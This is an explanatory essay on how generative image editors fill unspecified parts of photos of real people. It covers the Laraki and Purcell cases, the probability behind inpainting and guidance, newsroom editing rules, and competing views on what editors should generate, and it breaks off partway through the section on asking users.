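# How generative image editors fill underspecified requests involving real people

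## What a generative editor does with the parts of a picture it was not told about

A generative image editor alters an existing picture by generating new pixels with a trained model. People use these editors to turn a snapshot into a business portrait, for instance, or to extend a square photo to fit a tall poster. Most requests leave some details unspecified. A user who asks only for a taller photo hasn't specified what belongs in the added strip, but the editor must fill it. If the photo shows a real person, what the editor adds affects how that person appears to others.

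The best-known case dates from October 2024. Elizabeth Laraki, a product designer who had worked on Google Search and Google Maps, was due to speak at Upscale Conf, a conference on AI and user experience, when she saw an advertisement for it in which her photograph looked wrong. News18's *'Unbuttoned Blouse, Added Bra'* (2024) reproduced her post on X, in which she wrote, "Is my bra showing in my profile pic and I've never noticed...?" When she checked the original, no bra was showing. In the advertisement, her blouse was open further down and had lost its pockets, and a hint of underwear showed beneath it.

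According to Mashable's *‘Edited Photo To Unbutton My Blouse’* (2024), Laraki had sent the organisers a vertical photo, which a designer cropped to a square for the conference website. The person running the conference's social media had only the square version and needed a taller picture, so they used an AI expansion tool, which generated a new lower part. The hosts apologised and took the posters down, and within two days Laraki's post had more than two million views, as NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024) reported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 820* lists the tool's developer as unknown and classes the harm as unintentional.

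Laraki retold the story a year later on The Growth Podcast's *Crash Course in AI Product Design* (2025). In the transcript, *How to Design AI Products*, she recalls wondering at first whether the organisers wanted to make her "sexier for the conference", then calls what they did a "completely reasonable workflow". She also repeated the crop and expansion in several other tools. Many did worse than the one used for the poster, and Photoshop's expander gave her "enormous breasts". The trial was informal, with no count of tools or attempts, but it makes a fault specific to one product an unlikely explanation.

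### How the editors work

Many editors use a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to millions of pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate how to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean image remains.

Inpainting means generating the content of a marked region inside a picture. Zheng, Lan and Wang (2025), in *LanPaint*, treat it as a problem in conditional probability. Call the known pixels y and the missing ones x. The task is to draw x from p(x | y), the distribution of possible fills given what is already there. A standard diffusion model does not supply this directly, because it has learned how whole pictures look, x and y together. The simplest workaround goes step by step:

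1. The program fills the marked region with noise.
2. At each denoising step it overwrites the known region with the original pixels, plus as much noise as the picture should still contain at that step.
3. The network then removes a little noise from the whole picture, so that the fill takes shape next to the real surroundings.
4. At the end the known pixels are back in their original state and the region contains something new.

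This can leave a visible seam. RePaint reduces the problem by adding and removing noise several times at each step, which gives the fill more chances to fit its surroundings. LanPaint goes further by letting the noisy copy of the known region change in response to the fill during the calculation.

Outpainting, which products usually call "expand", generates content beyond a picture's original edges. *OutDreamer* (2025) describes inpainting as filling missing regions with "plausible and natural content" and outpainting as extending a picture's boundaries without a visible join. Both can use the same calculation. To make a square photo taller, the program places it on a taller canvas and marks the blank strip as the missing region. Each run starts from different noise, so the result depends partly on chance. The starting noise matters a good deal. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes that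 a model's prediction at the first step captures the overall layout, the main colours and the placement of objects.

In instruction-based editing, the user uploads a picture and types a request without marking a region, and the model generates a complete new picture. Mao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, write this as p(result | source picture, text). They trained their model on 3.92 million pairs of original and edited pictures, each with the instruction that connects them. Their editor builds the result from coarse to fine, starting with a single cell for the whole image and ending, for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with a grid of 32 by 32. They chose this design because diffusion editors denoise the entire picture at once, so changes "bleed" into areas that should have stayed as they were. Both kinds of editor regenerate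 the whole picture, including the parts they should preserve, and use the original only as very strong evidence about what to generate.

### What determines the fill

All of these methods draw from the same kind of distribution:

p(missing part | visible part, request)

Bayes' rule shows what happens when the request is thin. Writing m for the missing part, v for the visible part and r for the request,

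p(m | v, r) = p(m | v) × p(r | m, v) / p(r | v).

The term p(r | m, v) measures how well the request fits each possible fill. "Make this taller" fits a closed blouse and an open one equally well, so the term has the same value for both and cancels out. The choice between them then depends on p(m | v), which reflects how often each kind of fill appeared with a similar visible part in training. The less informative the visible part is, the closer p(m | v) gets to p(m), the overall frequency of each kind of fill that the model learned in training.

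The framing of the photo therefore matters as much as the wording of the request. T.J. Thomson, who researches visual communication at RMIT University, explained this in 2024 after an Australian broadcaster aired an altered picture of the politician Georgie Purcell. Thomson said that if the source photo shows her from head to hips, Photoshop extends the dress. If the photo stops at the neck or the middle of the torso, the software has to make up far more, and the results vary much more and sometimes include a bare midriff. Laraki's square crop was similarly tight.

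A tendency in the distribution can show up often without being strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the plausible fills for some crop are revealing and that a tool shows the user three independent options. The chance that none is revealing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one is revealing about 66% of the time. Even at 5% per fill, about one in seven sets of three would include a revealing option. But at 30%, all three would be revealing less than 3% of the time, so a user who looks closely nearly always has another option to pick.

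Tools also tend to draw from a sharpened version of the learned distribution, in which common results are more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a model gives a woman long hair in 60% of fills and short hair in 40%, and the tool squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so long hair now appears in 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%, of fills, with no change to the model. In the earlier example, the same sharpening would shrink the share of revealing fills from 30% to 16%. Sharpening reinforces whatever is already typical, whether or not that is modest.

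The real counterpart of this squaring is called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the request and once with an empty request, and the program moves the picture further in the direction in which the estimates differ. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* describes the effect as roughly that of sampling from p(picture) × p(request | picture)^β, where β sets the strength, and adds that guidance suppresses rarer kinds of result. The exponent applies only to the fit between picture and request, so squaring the whole probability is a simplification. The formula is also an approximation. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) cites several theoretical analyses showing that guided sampling differs from sampling from a sharpened distribution.

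Guidance can nevertheless shift attributes that the request never names, if the model associates them with the request. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for face photos of people in 33 occupations, without mentioning gender, and varied only the strength of guidance. With the model FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the settings that produced the fewest and the most women. Stronger guidance raised the men's share in 96.2% of the tested combinations of occupation and wording where most American workers in the occupation are men, but raised the women's share in only 39.6% of those where most are women. Kim and colleagues trace much of this difference to the model producing more women than men when the request is empty. Guidance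 pushes images away from what the model produces for an empty request, and so towards men. These models generated people from scratch, so the figures do not carry over to photo editors, but an editor that uses guidance performs the same calculation.

Settings such as the number of denoising steps also matter. In experiments on small test datasets, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that a few steps weakened a model's bias and many steps strengthened it. An editor's default, which is what it tends to produce where the picture and request leave the matter open, therefore depends partly on settings that most users never see.

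### Three kinds of gap

A request is underspecified when several visibly different results would satisfy it equally well. *SolveEdit* (2026), a benchmark for edits that require some reasoning, accounts for this by scoring against a set of acceptable edits for each picture and request, rather than a single correct image. Requests to edit photos of people can be underspecified in three ways.

The plainest case is a region missing from the original picture, such as the strip under Laraki's square crop. The editor can sometimes infer what belongs there from the rest of the picture, as when a visible left sleeve more or less shows what the right one looks like. But it can't infer what someone was wearing below the waist from a head-and-shoulders portrait, so it falls back on its default.

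A vague word leaves a different sort of gap. *Editor's Choice* (2026) uses the term "editing degrees of freedom" for the range of valid readings that an instruction allows. Changing the season to winter allows a fairly narrow range, whereas making a scene "appear formal" allows a very wide one. "Professional" and "better" are similarly open. A user who asks for a professional headshot wants the person to look different, but a model may have learned to associate "professional" with a jacket, a plain background, straightened hair and lighter skin. Vague requests don't always produce dramatic changes. When Mao and colleagues tried "look better" on their own editor, nothing happened, while "make the sky louder" removed a cloud.

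An editor can also change details the request never mentioned. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith describes how her boyfriend uploaded a photo of her and asked an AI tool to add a dalmatian on a leash. The tool added the dog, but it also gave her a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Her boyfriend had not noticed these changes. An inpainting tool that holds the known pixels fixed could not have made them outside the marked region, but an editor that regenerates the whole picture can. A user who asked only for a dog has no particular reason to inspect the face.

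### Unrequested embellishment, and why a real person matters

An unrequested embellishment is a change to a depicted person's appearance that nobody asked for and that the request did not require. Smith's arm had to end in a hand holding a leash, so a change to her fingers would not count, but the new teeth do. The change need not be flattering, so lighter skin or an open blouse counts as much as a smoother forehead.

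The second condition is harder to apply to an expanded photo, because the tool had to generate some kind of blouse, and any blouse would have details the request didn't specify. It is sensible to compare the result with a plainer fill. A blouse that stayed buttoned would have made Laraki's picture just as tall, so the request did not require the open one. When a request is vague, it remains unclear what it requires. Someone who asks for a "better" portrait may be delighted or appalled by whiter teeth, and an editor can't tell which from the wording alone.

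A fill can be false about Laraki because she wore a particular shirt, buttoned in a particular way, with pockets. If a user expands a drawing of an imaginary conference speaker, no fill is false, since there is no fact about what she wore. The original photo, which the organisers had once had, recorded Laraki's shirt, but better sampling would not have recovered it from the square crop. Zheng and colleagues prove that LanPaint draws exact samples from the conditional distribution, but that distribution is the one the model has learned. Even a model that had learned perfectly how women dress for portraits would produce a typical blouse, which could still be the wrong one. Viewers have no way to tell, and Laraki herself needed the original to be sure.

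The person depicted is also often not the user. Several people handled Laraki's photo. The person who expanded it had only the square crop, and Laraki didn't see the result until it was an advertisement. Smith's boyfriend made the request and was satisfied with the result. A tool can therefore fully satisfy its user and still misrepresent the person in the picture, which is why people disagree about what it should do when a request leaves part of the picture unspecified.

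Some people think the editor should fill in unspecified details with whatever is most likely, and the user should check the result before using it. A stricter view is that it should change only what the user asked for and keep any unavoidable addition as plain as possible. Others think it should ask a question, or show clearly different options, when the choice affects how someone looks. A fourth view is that the person in the picture should decide, because they may object to a result that the user likes.

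## The view that the tool should add what is most likely and the user should check it

Anything an image editor adds past the edge of a photo is a guess. People who hold this view want the editor to make the most probable guess, which has the smallest chance of error and is therefore the best choice if all wrong fills are equally bad. The user then checks the result, discards it if it is wrong, and is responsible for whatever they publish.

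A tool that treated plausible content as suspect would fail many ordinary users. If a user wants to extend a photo of a swimmer on a starting block, cropped at her chest, the most likely addition is the rest of her swimsuit and her bare legs. A tool that avoided bare skin would put her in trousers or refuse the edit. Dancers in leotards and photographers shooting beachwear for a catalogue would have the same problem.

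Some professionals also want the software to choose what to add. On Adobe's user forum, Coline Do (2026) argued in *Why was the prompt-free Generative Fill workflow removed from Adobe Photoshop* that leaving the prompt box empty was "a legitimate creative workflow" that sped up retouching and produced unexpected ideas. Adobe employees replied that the option still existed with the company's own model, Firefly Fill & Expand, though some other models require a prompt. When *Firefly Image 3 Retirement* (Bali, 2026) announced the withdrawal of an older model from Photoshop's fill and expand tools, one user replied that their business relied on it to remove or retouch items, mostly without prompts. People who complain on forums are not a representative sample, but these users clearly value unprompted guesses.

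### The Purcell broadcast

On 29 January 2024, Nine News in Melbourne introduced a story about duck hunting with a graphic that included Georgie Purcell, an Animal Justice Party member of the Victorian parliament. The photo came from a local newspaper, the Bendigo Advertiser, and according to The New Daily's *Nine apologises after MP photoshopped with ‘enlarged boobs’* (2024), it showed her in a dress that covered her stomach. In the broadcast version, according to CBS News' *Australian TV news channel sparks outrage for editing photo of lawmaker*, the white sleeveless dress had become a halter top and skirt that exposed her midriff. Purcell posted the two pictures side by side, pointed out the "enlarged boobs" and the more revealing outfit, and wrote that she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP.

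Hugh Nailon, the director of 9News Melbourne, apologised the next day. Khalil (2024) quoted his statement in full in *News channel sparks outrage over ‘sexist editing’ of female lawmaker’s image*. Nailon said that the graphics department had found a picture of Purcell online and resized it, and that "automation by Photoshop" had produced an image that did not match the original. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, responded: "Any changes to this image would have required human intervention and approval."

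Nine gave more detail to Australia's ABC News for *An AI-generated image of a Victorian MP raises wider questions* (Dunstan and Ortolan, 2024). Nine said its system held a tighter crop of the newspaper photo that ended above Purcell's waist. When someone dragged the frame downwards with Photoshop's Generative Expand tool, Nine said, the software generated the exposed midriff.

Many people took Adobe's reply as a rebuttal. The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse* reported it as meaning that the generative features alone could not have made the edit, which is a stronger claim than Adobe made. Cyber Daily (2024) repeated Photoshop tutor David Ewing's remark that someone must have selected the top and told the software to shorten it. Ewing was right that a person has to operate Photoshop, but the expand tool needs no instruction about clothes. Thomson (2024), in *Nine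 was slammed for ‘AI editing’ a Victorian MP’s dress*, noted that it can add content without a text prompt. When the news site Crikey left the prompt box empty, the tool generated revealing lower halves for female politicians.

Nine's statement about what produced the midriff is compatible with Adobe's statement about who approved it. Both are true if a Nine employee expanded the crop, received a bare midriff among the results and used it. Crikey compared this to a manufacturer being to blame for a flawed product even though a broken machine caused the flaw. Neither statement covers how many options the employee saw, or whether the others were any better.

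The larger bust fits Nine's account less well. Generative Expand adds pixels outside the original frame and blends the edge where they meet the photo, so it should not enlarge something well inside the picture, as one of Crikey's readers pointed out. CBS News noticed that a translucent grey square over part of the photo seemed to accentuate Purcell's chest, which may explain some of the difference.

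People who trust user review think Nine's review failed. Meredith Broussard, a data journalism researcher at New York University, told Dunstan and Ortolan that the person operating the program should have spotted the changes and not used the image. Broussard also concluded that people shouldn't necessarily trust AI's defaults, which fits this view less well.

### How current products apply the view

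Adobe's instructions follow this view closely. In an Adobe video tutorial, the presenter leaves the prompt box blank, explains that Generative Expand will take cues from the rest of the image, and receives three variations. A user who dislikes them can generate three more. The new content is on a separate layer that the user can switch off. For the web version, Adobe's *Expand images with generative AI*, updated in November 2025, includes a tip to leave the prompt empty for a fill based on the surrounding pixels. Adobe's instructions for phones, from March 2026, have no prompt step. In Lightroom, Adobe's program for managing and editing photos, the user can hold down an icon to see the photo without its expansion and then select "Keep", according to Adobe's *Extend photos with Generative Expand*, updated in August 2026.

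The tutorial site PhotoshopCAFE notes that Photoshop gives three variations with Adobe's Firefly model but only one with models from other companies, such as Google's Nano Banana. Devonian (2026), a user on Adobe's forum, reported that a test version of Photoshop showed one result at first, whichever model was selected, and three only on request.

This matters because the choice between options is one of the view's main safeguards. In the earlier illustration, where each fill has a 30% chance of being revealing, a user who sees one result has no non-revealing option 30% of the time, compared with less than 3% of the time for a user who sees three. Extra options help less when the tool strongly favors one kind of fill. If 90% of fills are revealing, 73% of sets of three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) contain only revealing fills, and 53% of users who request a second set will still have seen only revealing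 fills.

Google Photos has similar checks. Its AI Enhance option generates several results for the user to choose from, according to Google's *Edit your photos*. Users can also press and hold the preview to compare an edit with the original, and they can save the result as a separate copy. Google's advice for written or spoken edit requests is more relaxed. In *10 ways you can ask Google Photos to edit your photos*, Tran (2025) invites users to describe a change and "let Photos take care of the rest".

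Apple limits what its Extend tool in iOS 27 can generate to 25% on each side of a photo, according to iThinkDifferent's *iOS 27 Photos app adds powerful AI editing tools* (June 2026). If that means 25% of the photo's height, a strip added at the bottom makes up at most a fifth of the taller picture (0.25 / 1.25). The tool could not turn a headshot into a full-length portrait in one step, but it could add a midriff to a photo that stops just above the waist.

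Adobe's terms of use leave it to users to check the tool's guesses. In guidelines updated in May 2026, the company warns that generated content may be inaccurate or misleading and asks users to apply their judgment when "reviewing and validating" it. It also forbids them to spread deceptive content that could cause real-world harm, or to violate other people's privacy.

### Likely in general and likely for this person

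The model's estimate of a missing part, p(m | v) in the earlier notation, reflects its training pictures. A news picture of Purcell calls for something else:

p(m | v, this is Georgie Purcell, in this photo).

The most likely detail can be wrong for a particular person. GXpress' *Tummy tat a croptop giveaway, and Slimp says, 'Never in news'* pointed out that Purcell has a tattoo on her stomach, while the midriff that Nine broadcast had none. Untattooed stomachs may well be the most common kind in the training pictures, so a better estimate of how people usually look might even have made the same mistake more often.

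Defenders of the view can reply that the user can often supply what the crop removed, for example by typing "white dress", which takes a second. Photoshop 2026 also lets users guide a fill with a reference image, according to Fstoppers' *Photoshop 2026 Introduces Generative Fill With Reference Image*. The easiest remedy is to find a wider version of the photo, which leaves less to guess. This is a good answer for users who know what is missing, but someone who has seen only the crop may not know about the dress.

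The argument for the likeliest fill also assumed that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose, for illustration, that a bare midriff is correct in 60% of cases and a covered one in 40%, and that wrongly exposing someone is five times as bad as wrongly covering them. If wrongly covering someone costs 1 unit, the expected costs are:

- bare midriff: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- covered midriff: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The covered midriff is then the better choice, although it is less likely. A defender would say that the tool should not set these weights, because only the user knows what the picture is for, and in a swimwear catalogue covering the model is the worse mistake. That is a fair point about catalogues, where the model has agreed to the clothes and the user bears the consequences of any error. In Purcell's case, much of the harm fell on her. CBS News reported that she told the BBC people had used the picture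 to abuse her online.

### What a reviewer can see

To check a fill, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. Switching off the new layer in Photoshop reveals the old crop with a blank area beside it, and that crop doesn't show the rest of Purcell's dress. If Nine's account is right, its employee could have used every preview Adobe provides without learning that the outfit was wrong.

Checking whether a picture looks plausible can miss invented details, because these models learn to produce plausible pictures. When Dunstan and Ortolan had Photoshop expand a colleague's photo that stopped just above his chin, one of the results had a jumble of fingers at the end of his arms. Anyone would catch that error, but a neatly drawn shirt that he had never owned would pass. Adobe's tutorial promotes the tool as a way to fill in a cut-off edge "so no one will know the difference", and the person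 checking the picture may also be unable to tell what was added. As models improve, they make fewer obvious errors that might prompt a second look.

Purcell thought that whether people notice a crop top on a politician depends on the politician, although defenders can fairly object that it is strange enough for anyone to notice. If the software had put Jacinta Allan, the state premier, in a crop top, "they would have noticed", she said in remarks quoted by CBS News, "but they don't with me". If she was right, reviewers can miss a stereotype the tool produced because it matches what they expect of the person.

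Time pressure further weakens review. A graphics worker at a major Australian news network told Crikey (2024) that colleagues used Photoshop's AI features many times a day, and that "there is not a lot of people checking our work". Crikey linked this to researcher Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating most of a task can create more problems than it solves. People pay less attention to work that a machine mostly does. Defenders answer that a newsroom can hire more checkers, and that an employer who doesn't is at fault. But Crikey noted that most Photoshop users don't work for a newsroom.

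Sometimes the person who publishes a picture did not edit it and has no reason to suspect that anyone did. In January 2026 the American news channel MS NOW aired a portrait of Alex Pretti, a protester whom border agents had killed in Minneapolis. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that an AI model had altered his appearance and made his shoulders look broader. Whoever made the edit could have compared it with the original, but the channel said it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it had been altered.

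The natural reply is to label edited pictures. Google is adding Content Credentials, a record of how a picture was made and edited, to Google Photos, and Adobe forbids users to remove them. If the copy MS NOW found had still carried a label, the channel would have had a reason to look for the original. A label would have helped Nine less, because its employee already knew that the tool had added part of the picture.

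User review also gives the toolmaker feedback. Adobe told Guardian Australia that it continually tests its model for harmful stereotypes but also relies on users to report biased results (*Georgie Purcell photoshop scandal shows why transparency is crucial*, The Guardian, 2024). Those reports will probably understate the problem, because users may not notice a revealing fill, or may pick another without reporting it.

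Some people who hold the publisher responsible conclude that news publishers should not use these tools on photographs at all. Kevin Slimp, a columnist for the newspaper trade site GXpress, argues that users have a duty to know what can and can't be done to a photo, and says he would never use generative fill on a news image. Some of the outlets Thomson studied ban staff from generating any content with AI, while others allow only illustrations that nobody could mistake for photographs. A photographer who extends her own picture of a dancer can check the result much more easily than a news publisher can, because she saw the costume and can reject a wrong one at a glance.

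## The view that the tool should change only what was asked

Under a stricter view, the editor should leave every visible feature of the person unchanged unless the request requires changing it. Where the editor must invent something, it should continue what the picture shows in the least remarkable way, keeping the same garment, coverage and build.

The rule allows changes that the user never mentions if the edit needs them, as with Smith's hand on the leash. The swimmer cropped at her chest would still get bare legs, so the rule is not a preference for modest clothes. It differs from choosing the most likely fill when the visible part fits several outfits, as it apparently did in Nine's crop of Purcell. Under the rule, the editor should then extend the dress, even if its model rates a bare midriff as more likely.

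### Where the rule comes from

News organisations had a version of this rule decades before generative editing. In 1990, as the Associated Press (AP) moved to digital processing, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, told staff in a memo published by Nieman Reports that AP "does not alter photographs". Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, AP's 2023 guidance, applies that policy to generative AI, which staff may not use to add or remove any elements of a photo.

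Other agencies are as strict. dpa (2026), the German Press Agency, bars photos generated or manipulated with AI from its news services and holds its regular suppliers to the same rule by contract. Tobitt's *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'* (2026) reports that Reuters' editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, told a conference in March 2026 that the agency generates no pictures or video with AI. Agencies also enforce their limits when a picture looks harmless. In 2024 several withdrew a photo of the British royal family because the editing went beyond their standards. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* points out that this did not mean the picture was fake.

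Two sets of rules cover edits similar to the one in the Purcell case. France Médias Monde's *Guide to Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the French public broadcaster's journalism, lets staff reformat video with automatic cropping but forbids them to recreate the appearance of public figures with AI. A newsroom under that guide could have cropped Purcell's picture but not generated the rest of her. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, written for the 2026 edition of the photojournalism contest, also permits cropping but prohibits copying material along a photo's border to make a neater crop, "enhancing body, or costume size", and any use of generative fill. It also excludes AI enlargers, because they add information that the camera did not record.

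These rules mainly protect the audience, who expect a news photo to show what was in front of the camera. They are also stricter than the rule for editors: a picture desk that followed them would reject even the plainest blouse below the crop in Laraki's photo, because any blouse is an addition. Publishers of promotional pictures can be more relaxed. Ohio State University's *Photo editing with AI* lists extending "the environment" to fit a different size as acceptable, though that wording fits a strip of wall or lawn much better than someone's torso.

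Researchers who build editors arrived at a similar standard for a different reason. They need to know whether an editor followed the instruction and whether it changed anything else. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a test suite for editors, therefore scores "visual consistency", which includes whether the edited subject keeps attributes unrelated to the request. *SpatialReward* (2026) concerns a reward model, which is trained to score pictures so that developers can use the scores to improve an editor. Its scoring instructions for pictures of people look for a minimal edit and check for unmentioned changes in pose, gaze and face direction.

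The details of such scales matter when the subject is a person. *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for "catastrophic over-editing", to 5, for no unnecessary changes. A score of 4 covers "negligible" faults, such as minor changes in colour or texture. That tolerance is reasonable for the label on a bottle, but on a face a minor change in colour can lighten the complexion, and a minor change in texture can remove ten years of wrinkles.

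### Whether editors follow it

In December 2025, OpenAI promised that its new image model would change "only what you ask for" and keep people's appearance consistent, as quoted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Adds Realism to Its Powerful Image Generator* (2025). OpenAI's later announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), makes the more modest claim that the model is "better at editing only what you've asked for". Editors can change more than was asked even in simple scenes. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Liu and Alaniz asked FLUX.2 to turn the leftmost of three sculptures to marble, and it changed all three.

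Asking an editor to limit its changes does not reliably work either. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) tested five current commercial editors on previews of cosmetic surgery, using 15 pictures made from eight computer-generated faces. Each request named one change, either to the jaw and neck or to the nose, and told the editor to avoid beauty filters, skin smoothing and wrinkle removal and to keep the skin tone unchanged. The editors still tended towards "generic beautification". One jawline edit, for instance, smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes.

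Ilyosbekov then enforced the rule from outside. A program lined up the edited picture with the original, kept the edit only in the region that the request concerned, and restored the original everywhere else. For each pixel it calculated

result = original × (1 − w) + edited × w,

where w is 1 well inside the region, 0 outside it and somewhere between near the boundary. The typical colour change in the part of the face that should have stayed the same fell from 3.14 to 0.04 units, while the change in the target region barely fell, from 6.6 to 6.1. The sample is small, with one attempt per combination, but the restoration works by construction. It has a cost where an edit needs to cross the boundary: when an editor narrowed a jaw, the old outline sometimes showed through as a faint ghost.

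Pasting back the original would have preserved Smith's teeth, but it can't fill a strip added below a cropped portrait, because no original exists for that area. Newsroom rules only ban such additions, and the research standards mostly cover existing content, so the argument for a plain fill needs another basis.

### Unequal losses

The main argument takes the earlier point about unequal mistakes further, by asking how sure the editor must be before it chooses a revealing fill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a wrong plain fill costs 1 unit and a wrong revealing fill costs 50. Let q be the probability that the revealing fill is right, and suppose that otherwise the plain one is. The expected costs are:

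- revealing fill: (1 − q) × 50
- plain fill: q × 1

At q = 90%, the revealing fill has an expected loss of 5 and the plain fill 0.9, so the editor should choose the plain one even though it is wrong nine times in ten. The revealing fill is better only when 50 × (1 − q) is less than q, so q must exceed 50/51, or just over 98%.

The figure of 50 is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on it. If a wrong revealing fill is K times as bad as a wrong plain one, the threshold is K/(K + 1). That is 91% for a ratio of 10 and 83% for the ratio of 5 in the earlier example. For a ratio of 1 it is 50%, so an editor that always picks the more likely fill is also weighting the two errors, by treating them as equally bad.

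The calculation also assumes that the plain fill is right whenever the revealing one is wrong. This favors the plain fill, since an invented shirt will nearly always have the wrong seams or buttons, but correcting for it changes little. Even if the plain fill were always wrong, with a loss of 1 unit each time, the revealing fill would have to be more than 98% likely to be right to be the better choice.

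The two mistakes also affect different people. If a plain fill is wrong, the user has a dull poster or spends a minute on another attempt. If a revealing fill is wrong, most of the harm falls on the person in the picture, as it did in Purcell's case. Leaving the choice to the user does not correct this imbalance, because a user who considers only the effects on themselves may see little difference between the mistakes. The user can also undo a fill before anyone else sees it, whereas Laraki found the altered picture of herself in an advertisement. The law may hold the publisher responsible for some of the harm. Thomson notes that, depending on the jurisdiction, someone who can show that an altered image caused or could cause serious harm might have a defamation case. But a lawsuit comes after publication, and few people will sue over an unflattering conference poster.

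### Four requests

Expanding a portrait downwards is the simplest test of this view. If the photo reaches the middle of the chest and shows a buttoned shirt, the editor should continue the shirt to the new edge, buttoned and at the same width. If the photo stops at the neck, there is no garment to continue, so "the same coverage" has no definite meaning. The user can sometimes avoid the problem by adding the extra height above the head, where the editor has to invent only background and not the person's body, though the composition may suffer.

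An editor asked to remove a bag that covers someone's torso has to invent the part of the person behind it, even though the request seems more precise. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines removal as taking out an object and filling the space "with a consistent background". That works for a bag on a bench. Behind a bag on someone's chest there is a shirt, and a consistent fill would continue the fabric visible around the bag. This settles the shirt's colour and the length of its sleeves, but not whether the bag hid a slogan, a name badge or a pregnancy, all of which a plain fill would erase. Training doesn't necessarily teach the editor what is likely to be there. In some of the training examples that Zang and colleagues describe, one program locates and masks an object and another model fills the hole, so the "correct" answer is itself a guess about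 what was behind the object.

The rule is clear for a scratch across the cheek in an old photograph. The editor should continue the skin from either side and leave the moles and wrinkles alone. The rule becomes unreliable when the damage has destroyed an eye or the mouth, because the least remarkable mouth is an average one, which can make a grandmother look like someone else. Mirroring the surviving eye is a little better, although faces are not symmetrical. If most of the face is gone, the only result consistent with the rule is to leave the damage visible, which means refusing the request.

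Some families would prefer an invented face to a hole in a photo. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) studied people who used generative AI to edit personal photos. On average, they rated changes to the surroundings 4.16 for realness, compared with 3.30 for changes to people and 2.80 for changes to faces. Most of the edits to people were deliberate modifications, often to refine someone's looks, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about repairs. They suggest that users notice the difference between an invented tree and an invented face, and the study's title suggests that at least one user was happy with an edit that wasn't real.

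The rule is hardest to apply when a user asks the editor to make a headshot "professional", because the word is vague. People of every skin tone, face shape and hair texture have professional headshots, so the request does not require changing those features. It arguably does require a tidier background and more even light. The rule is less clear about clothes, because adding a jacket over a T-shirt and leaving the T-shirt alone are both reasonable readings of the request. An editor that follows the rule strictly will disappoint a user who expected a suit.

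### Objections

That disappointment underlies the common complaint that an editor trained to hold back will fail to do its job. In Ilyosbekov's experiment, FLUX 3 mostly returned the face unchanged when asked for the jaw and neck edit. Its typical change in the target region was 0.9 units, compared with 3.8 to 6.8 for the other four editors. A score that measures only preservation would rank it first. *Edit-Compass* shows a similar gap on visual puzzles, such as drawing the cheapest route across a map, where FLUX.1 Kontext scored 1.27 for following the instruction and 3.98 for consistency. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) calls the failure to apply a requested edit to a portrait "soft erasure".

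Defenders can answer that an editor that ignores a request has broken the rule, since the rule protects only what the request leaves alone. Making the requested change is also compatible in practice with preserving the rest of the image. When Ilyosbekov asked FLUX 3 to reshape noses instead, it changed them about as much as most of its rivals did and left the upper face nearly untouched, with no pasting back. Developers who want an editor to do both have to measure how well it makes the requested change as well as how much else it alters.

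Another worry is that a modest default imposes its own norm. Suppose an editor extends a beach photo and leaves the man bare-chested, but adds a T-shirt over the bikini top of the woman beside him. The edit implies that her body is improper and his is normal. The rule forbids this edit because "the same coverage" rules out adding clothes as well as removing them. A cardigan over Purcell's sleeveless dress would also have been an unrequested change.

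A double standard is still a concern when the picture gives no clue about how much the person is wearing, because the editor then goes by how harmful a wrong guess would be. If exposure harms women more than men, an editor that weighs those harms accurately will cover women more often. One remedy is to treat exposure as being as harmful for men as it is for women. Some men will then get a shirt they weren't wearing, but that is a minor error compared with building a double standard into the tool.

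A deeper objection is that no fill is neutral. Bare forearms are unremarkable in many office portraits, but a woman who covers her arms for religious reasons may find them as exposing as Purcell found the midriff. Proponents reply that "plain" should mean plain for the particular picture, and that a visible headscarf is a clue the editor should use. But many women who wear headscarves also wear short sleeves, so the editor would be guessing a woman's habits from her apparent religion. Long sleeves are not neutral either, though they are probably still the safer guess, for the reason given in the loss calculation.

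Defenders can concede this and still hold that some fills imply less about a person than others. A viewer is less likely to draw conclusions about someone in a plain dark jumper than about someone in an open blouse with lace underneath. But the jumper would be odd at a wedding and wrong for a nurse in uniform, and a portrait that stops at the neck may not show whether the person was at a wedding or in uniform. The toolmaker can choose one garment for everybody, or the editor can ask the user, who may know.

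## The view that the tool should ask or offer a choice

A user who wants a taller version of a cropped portrait often knows where the person in it was and what they were wearing. People who hold this view think the editor should draw on that knowledge whenever a missing detail affects how someone looks. It can ask before editing, or show versions that differ in that detail, such as one with a jacket and one without. If neither helps, it can leave the region blank and tell the user that the picture doesn't show what belongs there.

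*AmbiSteer* (2026), which deals with questions about pictures, makes a similar distinction. Its examples treat a response as good if it asks for clarification or lists the things the question might refer to, and as bad if it picks one arbitrarily.

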